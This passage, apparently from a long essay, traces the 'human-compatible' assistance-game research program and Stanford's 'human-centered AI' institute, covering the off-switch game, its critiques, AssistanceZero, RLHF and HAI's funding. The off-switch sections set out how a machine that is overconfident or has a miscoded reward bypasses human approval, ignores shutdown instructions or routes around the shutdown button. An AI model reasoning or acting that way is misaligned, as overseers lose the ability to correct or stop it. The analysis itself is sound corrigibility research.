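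- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴹ), the probability that the world moves to the state *s*′ after those actions.
- γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- πᴴ and πᴹ, the players' policies, or rules for choosing actions. The human's policy can use *s* and θ. The machine's can use only the current state and the history of states and actions.

The aim is to find the pair of policies that gives the highest expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, *r*₂ the reward at the second, and so on.

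Suppose the human takes out flour, eggs and a round tin. The machine can't observe that θ is "a chocolate cake for eight", but it can infer that the human wants some kind of cake and heat the oven. It should wait before chopping walnuts, because many people dislike them in cake. The human also has a reason to put the cocoa on the counter early, since both players do better if the machine guesses correctly.

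A few people were already working on something close to this problem under another name. Laidlaw and colleagues credit its introduction both to the Berkeley group in 2016 and to Alan Fern and colleagues, who in 2014 had studied a digital assistant that must infer its user's goal. The Berkeley version differed mainly in treating the human as a player who might adapt to the machine. Still, "human-compatible" does much better than "beneficial" on the three questions that distinguish a technical difference from branding. A researcher can state the problem in a sentence, has to model the person as well as the task, and can compare two assistants by how much reward the person ends up with.

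The game also supplies a formal definition of "beneficial", which Russell and his co-authors had said in the 2015 research priorities was missing. A machine is beneficial to the extent that it raises the reward under the person's true θ. Russell calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI, and in this setting a proof would show that the machine raises that reward under stated assumptions.

### The off-switch game

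Russell put the most emphasis on a theorem about shutdown. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers at MIRI had tried to fix this by adjusting the machine's goals, but at best the adjustments left it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposed making the machine uncertain about its goal.

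In the game, the machine is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to approve it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. The machine knows only these odds, while the person can judge the action itself. The expected values are:

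- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The person stops every bad action, so those cases cost nothing.
- Deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time: 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 15 = 4.7. The person now blocks some good actions and approves some bad ones.

In both cases the machine does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it has no rule about switches. It defers because the person's decision contains information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad.

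Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10. It gains 10 by acting and only 8 on average by deferring to the person who errs 20% of the time, so it bypasses the person. With these payoffs and this error rate, acting is the better choice whenever the machine is more than about 86% sure that the action is good.

This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the machine's respect for the switch depends on its being less sure than the person is reliable. For the case where the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, they derived an exact formula:

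Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Δ is the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options. *U* is the action's value to the person, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the machine's belief about it. π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises as *U* increases. E is the average over the machine's belief. Pr(*C*) is the probability of *C*, the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

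Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the machine extremely unsure reduces its usefulness, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their simulations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

The advantage of deferring can also be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Russell's book in which a digital assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. Neth then changes the range to −10 to 90, which raises the expected values to 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking. The assistant should then book without asking if the question would annoy Alice by more than half a point.

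### What happens when the prior is wrong

In these examples, the machine's beliefs about the odds are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that programmers make mistakes and that a mistake in the prior or the reward function can remove the incentive to defer. ("CIRL" is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

The +10 and −15 example shows why this matters better than the cake and hotel examples, where the stakes are too low. Suppose a programming error leads the machine to put the probability of a good action at 0.9 when it is really 0.7. With the person who errs 20% of the time, the machine calculates 7.5 for acting and 6.9 for deferring, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2.5 to the person and deferring is worth 4.7. The machine has bypassed the off switch when deferring would have been better for the person, and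 the only error in its reasoning is the probability it started with.

Carey built a more severe case. One time in ten, a wrong sign in the code gives the machine the wrong reward function. In half of those cases, the machine pursues an outcome worth -50 to the person and ignores instructions to shut down. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do. When Carey hard-coded the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, the person could expect to gain 0.9. But if the machine had another route to its goal where nobody could reach the shutdown button, it took that route.

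Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can check thoroughly, and that shutdown should still work if they have made large errors elsewhere. MIRI, which had its own approach to the same problem, paid for this research, but the argument is mathematical and anyone can check it.

People who defended assistance games generally accepted the mathematics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed mistaken models as a subject for future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* repeats Carey's point and treats corrigibility as an open research direction. Carey thought the framework could probably describe a machine with the small, verified module. One contributor to an online discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replied that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile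 than others. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Carey, because an off switch has to work when something else has already gone wrong.

Nayebi's more radical response, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, was to stop relying on uncertainty alone and give the machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and preserving access to the off switch rank ahead of finishing the task. Nayebi proves that this design produces the right behavior in a single round of the off-switch game. The design also abandons Russell's first principle, under which the machine has only one objective.

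Other critics came from the center itself. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, who both did doctoral research there, changed three assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post from 2022:

- The game lasts for many rounds. A machine that hears "switch off" learns that its proposal was bad, but it can do better by staying on and proposing something else. Letting the person say "wait" fixes this.
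- The person has to assess long plans. People make more mistakes about these than about single actions, and the machine then has more reason to overrule them. Asking about one small action at a time helps.
- Questions cost something. A household robot that asks permission before rinsing each plate is safe and nearly useless, so the best policy is sometimes to act without asking.

Fixing the second problem makes the third worse. Freedman and Gleave thought the failures were fairly mild, because a machine that ignored the instruction would usually pause or act cautiously and be unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. A commenter was less reassured, arguing that the framework lets people correct the machine's beliefs about its objective but not deeper faults in how it forms those beliefs.

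Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the person perfectly rational and gave the machine private information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The machine knows whether its code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and the person knows which version is running. Running old code on a new system does little harm (−1), but running new code on an old system crashes the computer (−5). Code that matches the system earns 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. If the machine always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

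These papers make "human-compatible" look more like the name of a research program than a slogan, since people working under the label could show that its central result was narrower than it first appeared. The word "provably" also looks rather ambitious, because the proofs, though correct, apply only to a machine that has the right prior, deals with a fairly reliable person and loses little by asking questions. Neth adds that the machine must maximize expected value and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to these rules.

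### What the center worked on

The center published on much more than assistance games. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) covers the year to May 2023, during which the center's students published 32 papers. It groups the center's work into five themes: assistance games, recommender systems, attacks on deep learning systems, cooperation among several agents, and the effects of AI on society. None of the publications it lists has "assistance game" in the title, although at least four are about learning rewards or learning from human feedback. Titles are a rough guide, but they suggest that most of the center's researchers were not working directly on assistance games.

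Some of the broader work was close to the original concern. Researchers studying recommender systems asked how to estimate and penalize the changes an algorithm causes in users' preferences. This matters for assistance games because a machine could satisfy people more easily by making them want something simpler. The papers on the mathematical theory of learning from recorded data, by contrast, would fit just as well in any good machine learning department. The center's research now included work that didn't need the "human-compatible" label, though this isn't necessarily relabelling, since the report does not present those papers as assistance games.

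In the best-known result of the year, the center's researchers found a way to beat a top program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, using a strategy too silly to fool any human player. Russell used this as evidence that engineers can't rely on a system just because it seems to work. In the report, "provably" safe and beneficial means that it must be possible to prove that a system will work in a wide range of expected and unexpected situations. This goal is broader than showing that a machine will defer to a person, and closer to verification.

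In October 2022, the National Science Foundation paid for a workshop on this broader goal, the center's first event held with government money. It was called the Workshop on Provably Safe and Beneficial AI, although the foundation had left "beneficial" out of its 2015 letter. The 51 participants included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, as well as philosophers, lawyers and people from health care and defense. They set out to write a research agenda for AI systems that engineers can verify.

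Participants in a separate online workshop on the ethical design of AI discussed ethical principles, human-centered design and governance. In Russell's account, they considered what people should want from AI systems, while participants in the Berkeley workshop considered how to build systems that would provide it. This friendly kind of boundary work gave "human-centered" researchers a role but put them at a different meeting from the people designing the technical methods.

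By 2026 the center's annual workshop covered most of AI safety. About 250 people received invitations to the tenth workshop, held at Asilomar from June 4 to 7. In its call for posters, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) listed 15 topics, including interpretability, safeguards for language models, formal verification, AI governance and AI ethics. It listed assistance games and human-AI collaboration together as one topic. The organizers also welcomed posters on other topics.

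So the label, which had started with a method, became something of an umbrella term, and the money supported a community more than it supported Russell's particular theory of how to build AI. That is not a failure by the standard Open Philanthropy set in 2016, which was to bring people into the field. Four students finished doctorates in the year of the progress report. One went to DeepMind, one to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, one to a postdoctoral position at Berkeley, and one, Gleave, to the safety research company FAR.ai.

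### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, such as small grids where the person had fewer than 20 possible goals. Planning under uncertainty about the person's goal is computationally difficult, and the machine also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger problem using a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, in which players build things from blocks. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. Both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1.

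A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plans by simulating sequences of moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and AssistanceZero uses these predictions to plan.

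To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and tried eight ways of modeling them. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with planning.

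These are the results with that combined model, averaged over 1,000 houses for the first two assistants:

| Assistant | Human's actions | House completed | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | None |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed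 others like them.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work in a setting with an enormous number of goals. It doesn't show that they work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with one trained by the kind of imitation that usually comes before RLHF. They thought RLHF would be hard to apply to their game, partly because a rater can't easily judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

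The paper had funding under both the "human-compatible" and "human-centered" labels. Its acknowledgments list Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and a National Science Foundation award to Anca Dragan, one of its authors, under the agency's Human-Centered Computing program.

### How hard the games are to solve

The theoretical paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) shows why large assistance games are difficult even in principle. In its model, a human and an assistant interact repeatedly. In each round the human has a preference and takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference. They have to develop a kind of code in which the human's actions both earn reward and signal what the assistant should do.

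The number of possible codes grows very quickly. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. The two players earn on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. It shrinks faster if the players agree on a shared codebook beforehand.

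They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a game with helpful structure, such as building houses in Minecraft.

The guarantee holds only if the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which few people would do in everyday tasks. It also requires the assistant to learn the reward after each round, whereas in the original game the reward is hidden from it. The paper therefore strengthens the mathematics, but the assistant still needs a good model of human behavior.

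Assistance games aim to help people by working out their goals. Some of the center's researchers have also looked for ways to help without inferring a goal or reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase its user's ability to bring about the changes they want. Dragan also co-authored the paper. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them.

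### Whether AI companies use the method

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its models by solving assistance games, though some may have tried without disclosing it. Published accounts describe a different approach. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a dominant framework for training models after their initial training on text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly.

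RLHF shares Russell's third principle, since it infers people's preferences from their behavior. It largely drops the second, that the machine should be uncertain about those preferences. The model is trained toward a score, and the basic method doesn't require it to track what it doesn't know about the user's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this gives a model little incentive to ask clarifying questions and some incentive to produce answers that fool the people rating them.

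They propose, as future work, replacing RLHF with an assistance game in which the actions are chat messages. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to work out the task over several messages, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. This would bring back Carey's problem in a new form, because the assistant would be learning to help a simulated person, and any mistake in the simulation would affect what it learned about real people.

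## "Human-centered AI" as a university institute: Stanford HAI

In its first full year, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) took in $17.8 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had given the Berkeley center for its first five years. HAI's founders made three commitments broad enough to involve all seven of Stanford's schools, from medicine to law, but they did not attach a technical proposal like the assistance game to the "human-centered" label.

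### The three commitments

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy announced the initiative in October 2018. Li was a computer scientist who had just spent a sabbatical as chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and Etchemendy was a philosopher and former provost of Stanford. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), they wrote that AI's next frontier "must be humanistic as well" as technological. They worried about job insecurity, convincing fake content and biased algorithms. They did not mention machines that resist correction or pursue the wrong objective, the problems Russell had opened his center to study.

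Their perspective rested on three ideas, which the institute still uses:

- Human impact: researchers should study how AI affects society, and their findings should guide its development.
- Augmentation: AI should enhance what people can do and not replace them.
- Intelligence: AI should draw on the versatility and depth of human intelligence.

The initials spell HAI, as Stanford HAI's *About* page now points out.

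The first idea gives economists, lawyers and sociologists a subject but doesn't require new methods. The second is the most specific because it seems to rule something out, but it is hard to apply to a particular piece of software. A program that lets one paralegal do the work of three augments that paralegal, and whether it replaces the other two depends on their employer. The third is a hypothesis about how to make AI better, and Etchemendy called it "a bet" at the launch. Research aimed at making AI more capable was one of HAI's three official priorities, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant call had excluded it.

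A system could fit all three ideas and still be misaligned. For example, a diagnostic assistant might reason somewhat like a doctor, help doctors work faster, and have a team of sociologists studying its effects, yet still recommend unnecessary scans if the hospital trained it to maximize billing.

The institute opened on March 18, 2019, with a symposium for more than 900 people. Bill Gates spoke, and the governor of California gave the closing address. About 200 professors had agreed to take part, and Stanford planned to hire at least 20 more. The university's account, Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists Russell, Bengio and Hinton among the institute's first "distinguished fellows". Russell therefore had a role at a "human-centered" AI institute while running a center for "human-compatible" AI, and evidently saw no conflict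 between the two.

### Where the money came from

Stanford reportedly hoped to raise more than $1 billion for the institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019). HAI's annual reports, beginning with Stanford HAI (2021), give these totals for years ending in August:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $17.8 million | $9.8 million |
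| 2021 | $29.7 million | $19.8 million |
| 2022 | $64.9 million | $27.3 million |
| 2023 | $77.0 million | $20.8 million |
| 2024 | $39.1 million | $30.7 million |
| 2025 | $36.2 million | $34.5 million |

Income over the six years totaled about $265 million. That figure excludes additions to the endowment's principal, so it doesn't show whether Stanford reached its goal.

Gifts and other income made up more than 80% of the total every year, and sponsored research never more than about 7%. HAI's directors therefore depended much more on persuading donors than on competing for research funding, and a phrase that anyone can understand helps with that. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and his wife, Michelle Yee, pay for HAI's largest grants, and Hoffman chaired the advisory council. The investor Steve Denning and his wife, Roberta, supported the smaller "seed" grants early on, before Dalio Philanthropies,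 the investor Ray Dalio's charity, took over. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for most of the policy initiatives.

Companies can buy memberships in Stanford HAI. The institute's *HAI Founding Members Program* describes the most expensive tier, and its *Industry* page lists the rest. Each of the three higher tiers includes a "wallet", money from the fee that supports research of interest to the member.

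| Tier | Yearly fee | Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | $5,000,000 | $1,155,000 |
| Strategic | $1,000,000 | $550,000 |
| Impact | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Ecosystem | $75,000 | None |

Founding members join for three years and can spend the wallet on projects that match their own "AI and ML priorities". Companies at the $1 million tier now direct a larger share of what they pay than in 2022, when their wallet was $400,000.

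Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) puts research collaborations with companies at $4.5 million for the year, nearly as much as HAI's own grants, which came to $4.8 million plus $2 million in cloud computing credits. In 2024–25 the institute secured $22 million through its industry programs, a figure that may include commitments for later years.

### Three grant calls

HAI's first large call for proposals, *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI Hoffman-Yee Research Grants* (2019), offered about six teams up to $500,000 each for a year. Up to three of them could then receive as much as $2 million more. Only Stanford faculty could lead a team. HAI suggested four to six lead researchers per team and expected them to come from at least three departments or schools.

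Projects had to support HAI's research vision. Reviewers then judged whether each project would start lasting collaborations across disciplines, preferably covering two of the three commitments. They also judged how bold it was, especially compared with what existing funders support, and whether it would train future leaders. None of these criteria measures how human-centered a project is. The comparison with existing funders suggests that HAI wanted to fund research that would not otherwise happen, as the Future of Life Institute had in 2015.

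Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* call has nearly identical criteria. HAI now said it was particularly interested in scientific discovery, education and robotics. It also told applicants it was developing a framework for human-centered AI research, and asked "in what ways, if any" their approach related to it. So, seven years after HAI's launch, a team could apply for half a million dollars of human-centered AI funding and answer that its approach had no connection with the framework. In November 2026, seven teams won a total of $3.5 million.

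The seed grants are smaller and cover an even wider range of topics. In its *2026 Seed Grants* call, Stanford HAI expected to make about 25 one-year awards of up to $75,000. It invited engineering, clinical, historical and ethnographic work, including book research and series of talks. Possible subjects ranged from climate change to the "spiritual dimensions" of AI. The call didn't mention AI safety by name. The topic closest to alignment was "interpretable, trustworthy, and fair AI", which HAI listed under human impact alongside race, ethnicity and gender studies.

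Going by Myers's findings, $75,000 would rarely redirect a professor's research, but it could pay for a first attempt at something the professor already wanted to try. HAI says about $12 million in seed grants led to more than $25 million from other funders. That is good evidence that the grants helped researchers get started, but it also means other funders were willing to pay for much of this work without the label.

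### Fifteen funded projects

The table below classifies 15 projects described in Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023): all six winners of the 2022 Hoffman-Yee competition, six projects with seed grants and three with cloud computing credits. It uses five categories: alignment or safety, human-computer interaction, social science, AI applied to another field, and general AI research. The fifth was added because a third of the projects fit none of the first four.

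| Project | Grant | Main category |
|---|---|---|
| Building societal values into social media algorithms | Hoffman-Yee | Alignment or safety |
| Whether shared AI models make outcomes more uniform | Cloud | Alignment or safety |
| Decision systems that reflect minority perspectives | Seed | Human-computer interaction |
| Digital résumés for online workers | Seed | Human-computer interaction |
| How textbooks depict diversity and sustainability | Seed | Social science |
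| Fairer school assignment in San Francisco | Seed | Social science |
| Matching immigrants to places to live | Hoffman-Yee | Social science |
| Risk scores for diabetes, epilepsy and opioid overdose | Hoffman-Yee | Applied to medicine |
| Analyzing videos of open surgery | Cloud | Applied to medicine |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | Seed | Applied to geology |
| Improving large "foundation" models | Hoffman-Yee | General AI |
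| Working out what happened from several kinds of evidence | Hoffman-Yee | General AI |
| Computing modeled on the brain's dendrites | Hoffman-Yee | General AI |
| Testing how well AI predicts physical events | Cloud | General AI |
| Learning from explanations | Seed | General AI |

The sample is small, and HAI chose it from projects it was proud of. By then HAI had made 90 research grants, and it gave computing credits to another 70 projects that year. The categories are based on short descriptions, and several projects could fit in other categories. The foundation model project, for example, also covered social responsibility, and the one on minority perspectives could count as alignment.

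Alignment is a small part of the list, even counting borderline entries. None of the descriptions mentions loss of control or whether people could correct a very capable system.

The social media project shows that funding for "human-centered" AI could still pay for alignment research in the ordinary sense. Feeds usually rank posts by the engagement they are likely to attract. The team, led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, used social science research on anti-democratic attitudes to develop a measure an algorithm could use, then built a feed that showed less content expressing those attitudes. In an online experiment with nearly 2,000 American partisans, the feed reduced political animosity without reducing engagement, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The team stated a problem, changed the system's objective and ran an experiment that could have failed.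 None of those steps came from the idea of "human-centered" AI, but funding under that label paid for a group that included computer scientists, psychologists and a law professor.

Other projects had much less to do with the label. Stefano Ermon and colleagues used HAI's computing credits to develop a new way of training language models. Models trained this way beat the older model GPT-2 on standard tests, and the work won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. In 2024–25, HAI's company program supported "Attention Factors for Statistical Arbitrage", a paper on making money from small, temporary differences in the prices of related stocks. A definition of "human-centered" broad enough to include that paper would probably exclude very little.

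### Whether the label excluded anyone

HAI keeps proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers ever rejected one for not being human-centered enough. Its calls for proposals suggest that this would be difficult, because both a mathematician who studies AI shutdown and a critic who thinks universities should stop building AI could fit under "intelligence" or "human impact".

The stricter rules concern who does the research. Researchers outside Stanford can't lead a project. In 2019, HAI also expected Hoffman-Yee teams to span at least three departments or schools, so a group of theorists from one department would have struggled to win a grant for proving theorems about off switches. This expectation may have put some technical alignment research at a disadvantage, even though the call didn't rule out the subject.

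HAI also requires applicants to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive funding. They write a statement about how their research might harm society and what they would do about it, and a panel responds. *ESR* (2021), a paper from the Stanford group that developed the review, found that the panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to include diverse stakeholders, dual use (research that people could also use to cause harm) and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers felt the process had influenced their project's design.

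That is probably the clearest sign that the label changed how people worked, since ordinary university ethics boards consider harm to the people in a study, not harm to society. All the researchers also said they would submit future projects to the panel, but this is weaker evidence of approval than it sounds, because they couldn't get HAI's money otherwise.

### What the breadth made possible

HAI could house projects that no single department would have run. One is the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI research, investment, regulation and public opinion. The first edition came out in 2017, before HAI opened, but HAI later gave the index staff and publicity. People downloaded the 2024 edition 135,000 times.

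HAI also moved quickly on large language models, opening the Center for Research on Foundation Models in 2021 under the computer scientist Percy Liang. The center coined the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. It later built HELM, a public system for testing language models, and in 2023 began grading developers on how much they disclose about their models. In 2024–25 it tested 78 language models on five sets of safety questions. Safety researchers can use this work whether or not they care about the "human-centered" label.

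Li and Etchemendy proposed in March 2019 that the US government provide computing power and data to academics, who could not afford what companies had. HAI recruited other universities and companies to support the proposal and published a blueprint in 2021. Four senators introduced a bill in 2023, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot the next year. Stanford HAI (2024) presents the plan as a counterweight to the power of large companies. HAI also had its own interest in the plan, which would help university AI laboratories, including Stanford's.

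From 2022, HAI ran a three-day course on AI for congressional staff. Rob Reich, a political theorist and HAI senior fellow, spent most of 2024 as a senior adviser to the new US AI Safety Institute. Michael Sellitto, HAI's deputy director, left in 2022 to lead work on geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic.

The institute's most direct link to AI safety is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a partner since the launch. (It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.) The Stanford center's researchers develop rigorous methods for building AI systems and establishing confidence in their behavior, which is close to what the 2015 research priorities called verification. The center's *Industry Affiliates Program* page shows that it has its own corporate members, so the partnership doesn't necessarily mean that HAI paid for its research. The arrangement let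 HAI include safety without deciding how much of its own money to spend on it.

### Criticism and replies

HAI drew its first criticism within days of opening. It had declared that the creators of AI "must be broadly representative of humanity", but on March 21, 2019, Chad Loder pointed out on Twitter that the institute's website listed 121 faculty members, none of them Black. According to the technology site Packt Hub, the institute quickly added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the opening but had been missing from the page.

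This corrected the list but did not really answer the complaint. HAI did more over the following years, including funding fellowships with Stanford's center for the study of race and ethnicity. In its first annual report, it promised to keep assessing its efforts to promote equity. Michele Elam, a scholar of African American literature, joined its leadership.

Critics also asked why the people who had built the technology should be in charge of making it humane. They had reason to ask, since 15 of the 17 people on the first advisory council were listed under the name of a company or an investment firm, including Google, Microsoft and Sequoia Capital. Kate Crawford asked a related question from the stage, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019): "Who is the 'we' that is responsible?" She doubted that private companies could regulate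 themselves as AI spread.

James Landay, a computer scientist and co-founder of HAI who oversaw its grants, defended the corporate program by saying that researchers learn about real problems from companies and can influence companies' ideas of what human-centered AI should be. HAI also requires openness. It shares results from the program with the public and intends to release any software as open source. Such memberships were common at Stanford, with 68 departments participating, according to the Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019).

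HAI's foundation model center graded Google on transparency while Google was a member, and HAI described the results for the ten leading developers as alarming. The evidence doesn't suggest that HAI protected its sponsors from criticism. Sponsorship more likely affects which topics HAI studies. A company with a $550,000 wallet can make a project on its own priorities happen, and there is no similar funding for questions that companies would rather avoid.

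The hardest criticism to answer is that the name is vague, because its vagueness was so useful. "Human-centered AI" at Stanford does poorly on the three questions that separate a distinct research program from branding. It doesn't define one shared problem, its researchers use the methods of their own fields, and it gives them no common standard for deciding which of two systems is better.

At the launch, Etchemendy said that the institute did not have answers to the difficult questions and wanted to bring people together to find them. Landay has tried to make the phrase "human-centered AI" more precise. In 2022 he gave a series of talks titled "'AI for Good' Isn't Good Enough", which called for human-centered AI instead. The framework in the 2026 grant calls continues that effort, but applicants can still get funding without using it.

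### The institute in 2026

HAI is now much larger than the institute Li and Etchemendy opened. The Stanford AI Lab, which dates from the early 1960s, joined it in 2025. Stanford Data Science merged with it in 2026 under the HAI name, and the university calls the combined institute the "front door" for AI and data science. Data Science brought a supercomputer called Marlowe and several research centers, including the Center for Decoding the Universe, a partnership with Stanford's astrophysicists.

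Landay is the sole director. Li has the title of founding director, co-chairs the advisory council with the former Stanford president John Hennessy, and advises the current president on AI. Etchemendy remains a senior fellow. Russell Wald, who built the policy program, is executive director.

HAI still states its three original commitments as beliefs, but it has reorganized its research under three new headings: speeding up discovery, transforming education, and understanding and shaping AI for the good of society. AI safety isn't one of them, though it could fit under the third. On AI safety, HAI describes itself as an alternative to "the extremes dominating public conversation". This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, since it presents the institute as the sensible middle without saying who the extremes are.

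The merger also makes the label less informative. In 2019, "human-centered" at least distinguished the new institute from Stanford's existing AI laboratory. That laboratory is now part of HAI, as are astronomers who use machine learning to study galaxies, so a Stanford researcher can work under the label without changing their research.

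## "Human-centered AI" in human-computer interaction research

Researchers in human-computer interaction gave "human-centered AI" a narrower meaning than Stanford's institute did. They focused mainly on whether people stay in control of an automated system while using it. They also had an older claim to the term, because they had been designing technology around its users for decades.

### From human-centered design to human-centered AI

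Engineers once expected people to adapt to machines. Xu (2025) writes in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* that before the Second World War, a machine's performance depended mainly on its operator's training and skill. After the war, designers began to fit the machine to the operator.

Human-centered design grew out of that change. Designers find out what users need, build something, watch people use it and fix what goes wrong. If nurses keep entering ten times the intended dose on an infusion pump, a human-centered designer changes the keypad before blaming the nurses. Wang and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, value-sensitive design extended this concern to people affected by a technology they don't operate, such as the patient attached to the pump.

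Fiebrink and Gillies applied the idea to machine learning. Researchers often describe machine learning as algorithms that model data, which hides the work of the people who gather the data, decide what to model and tune the result. Their "human-centered machine learning" included recognizing that work and designing around it.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, became the best-known advocate of "human-centered AI" in human-computer interaction. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) contains the framework that most later writers cite. The February 10 version had the subtitle "Trusted, Reliable & Safe". Less than two weeks later, Shneiderman changed it to "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it.

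When the journalist John Markoff portrayed Shneiderman as a critic of AI, Shneiderman told the University of Maryland that he was "really an advocate of HCI" (human-computer interaction) and preferred to take positive positions. The label "human-centered AI" helped him do that because, like "beneficial AI", it let a researcher object to the direction of the field without seeming to oppose AI.

### Two axes instead of one scale

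Shneiderman was responding to a ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The car industry's six levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern.

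On such a scale, every step toward automation takes some control away from the person, and full autonomy looks like the goal. Shneiderman, who admits to having repeated the idea in his own textbook, rejects both assumptions. He treats computer automation and human control as separate axes, so a system can be high on both. Three everyday examples show the difference:

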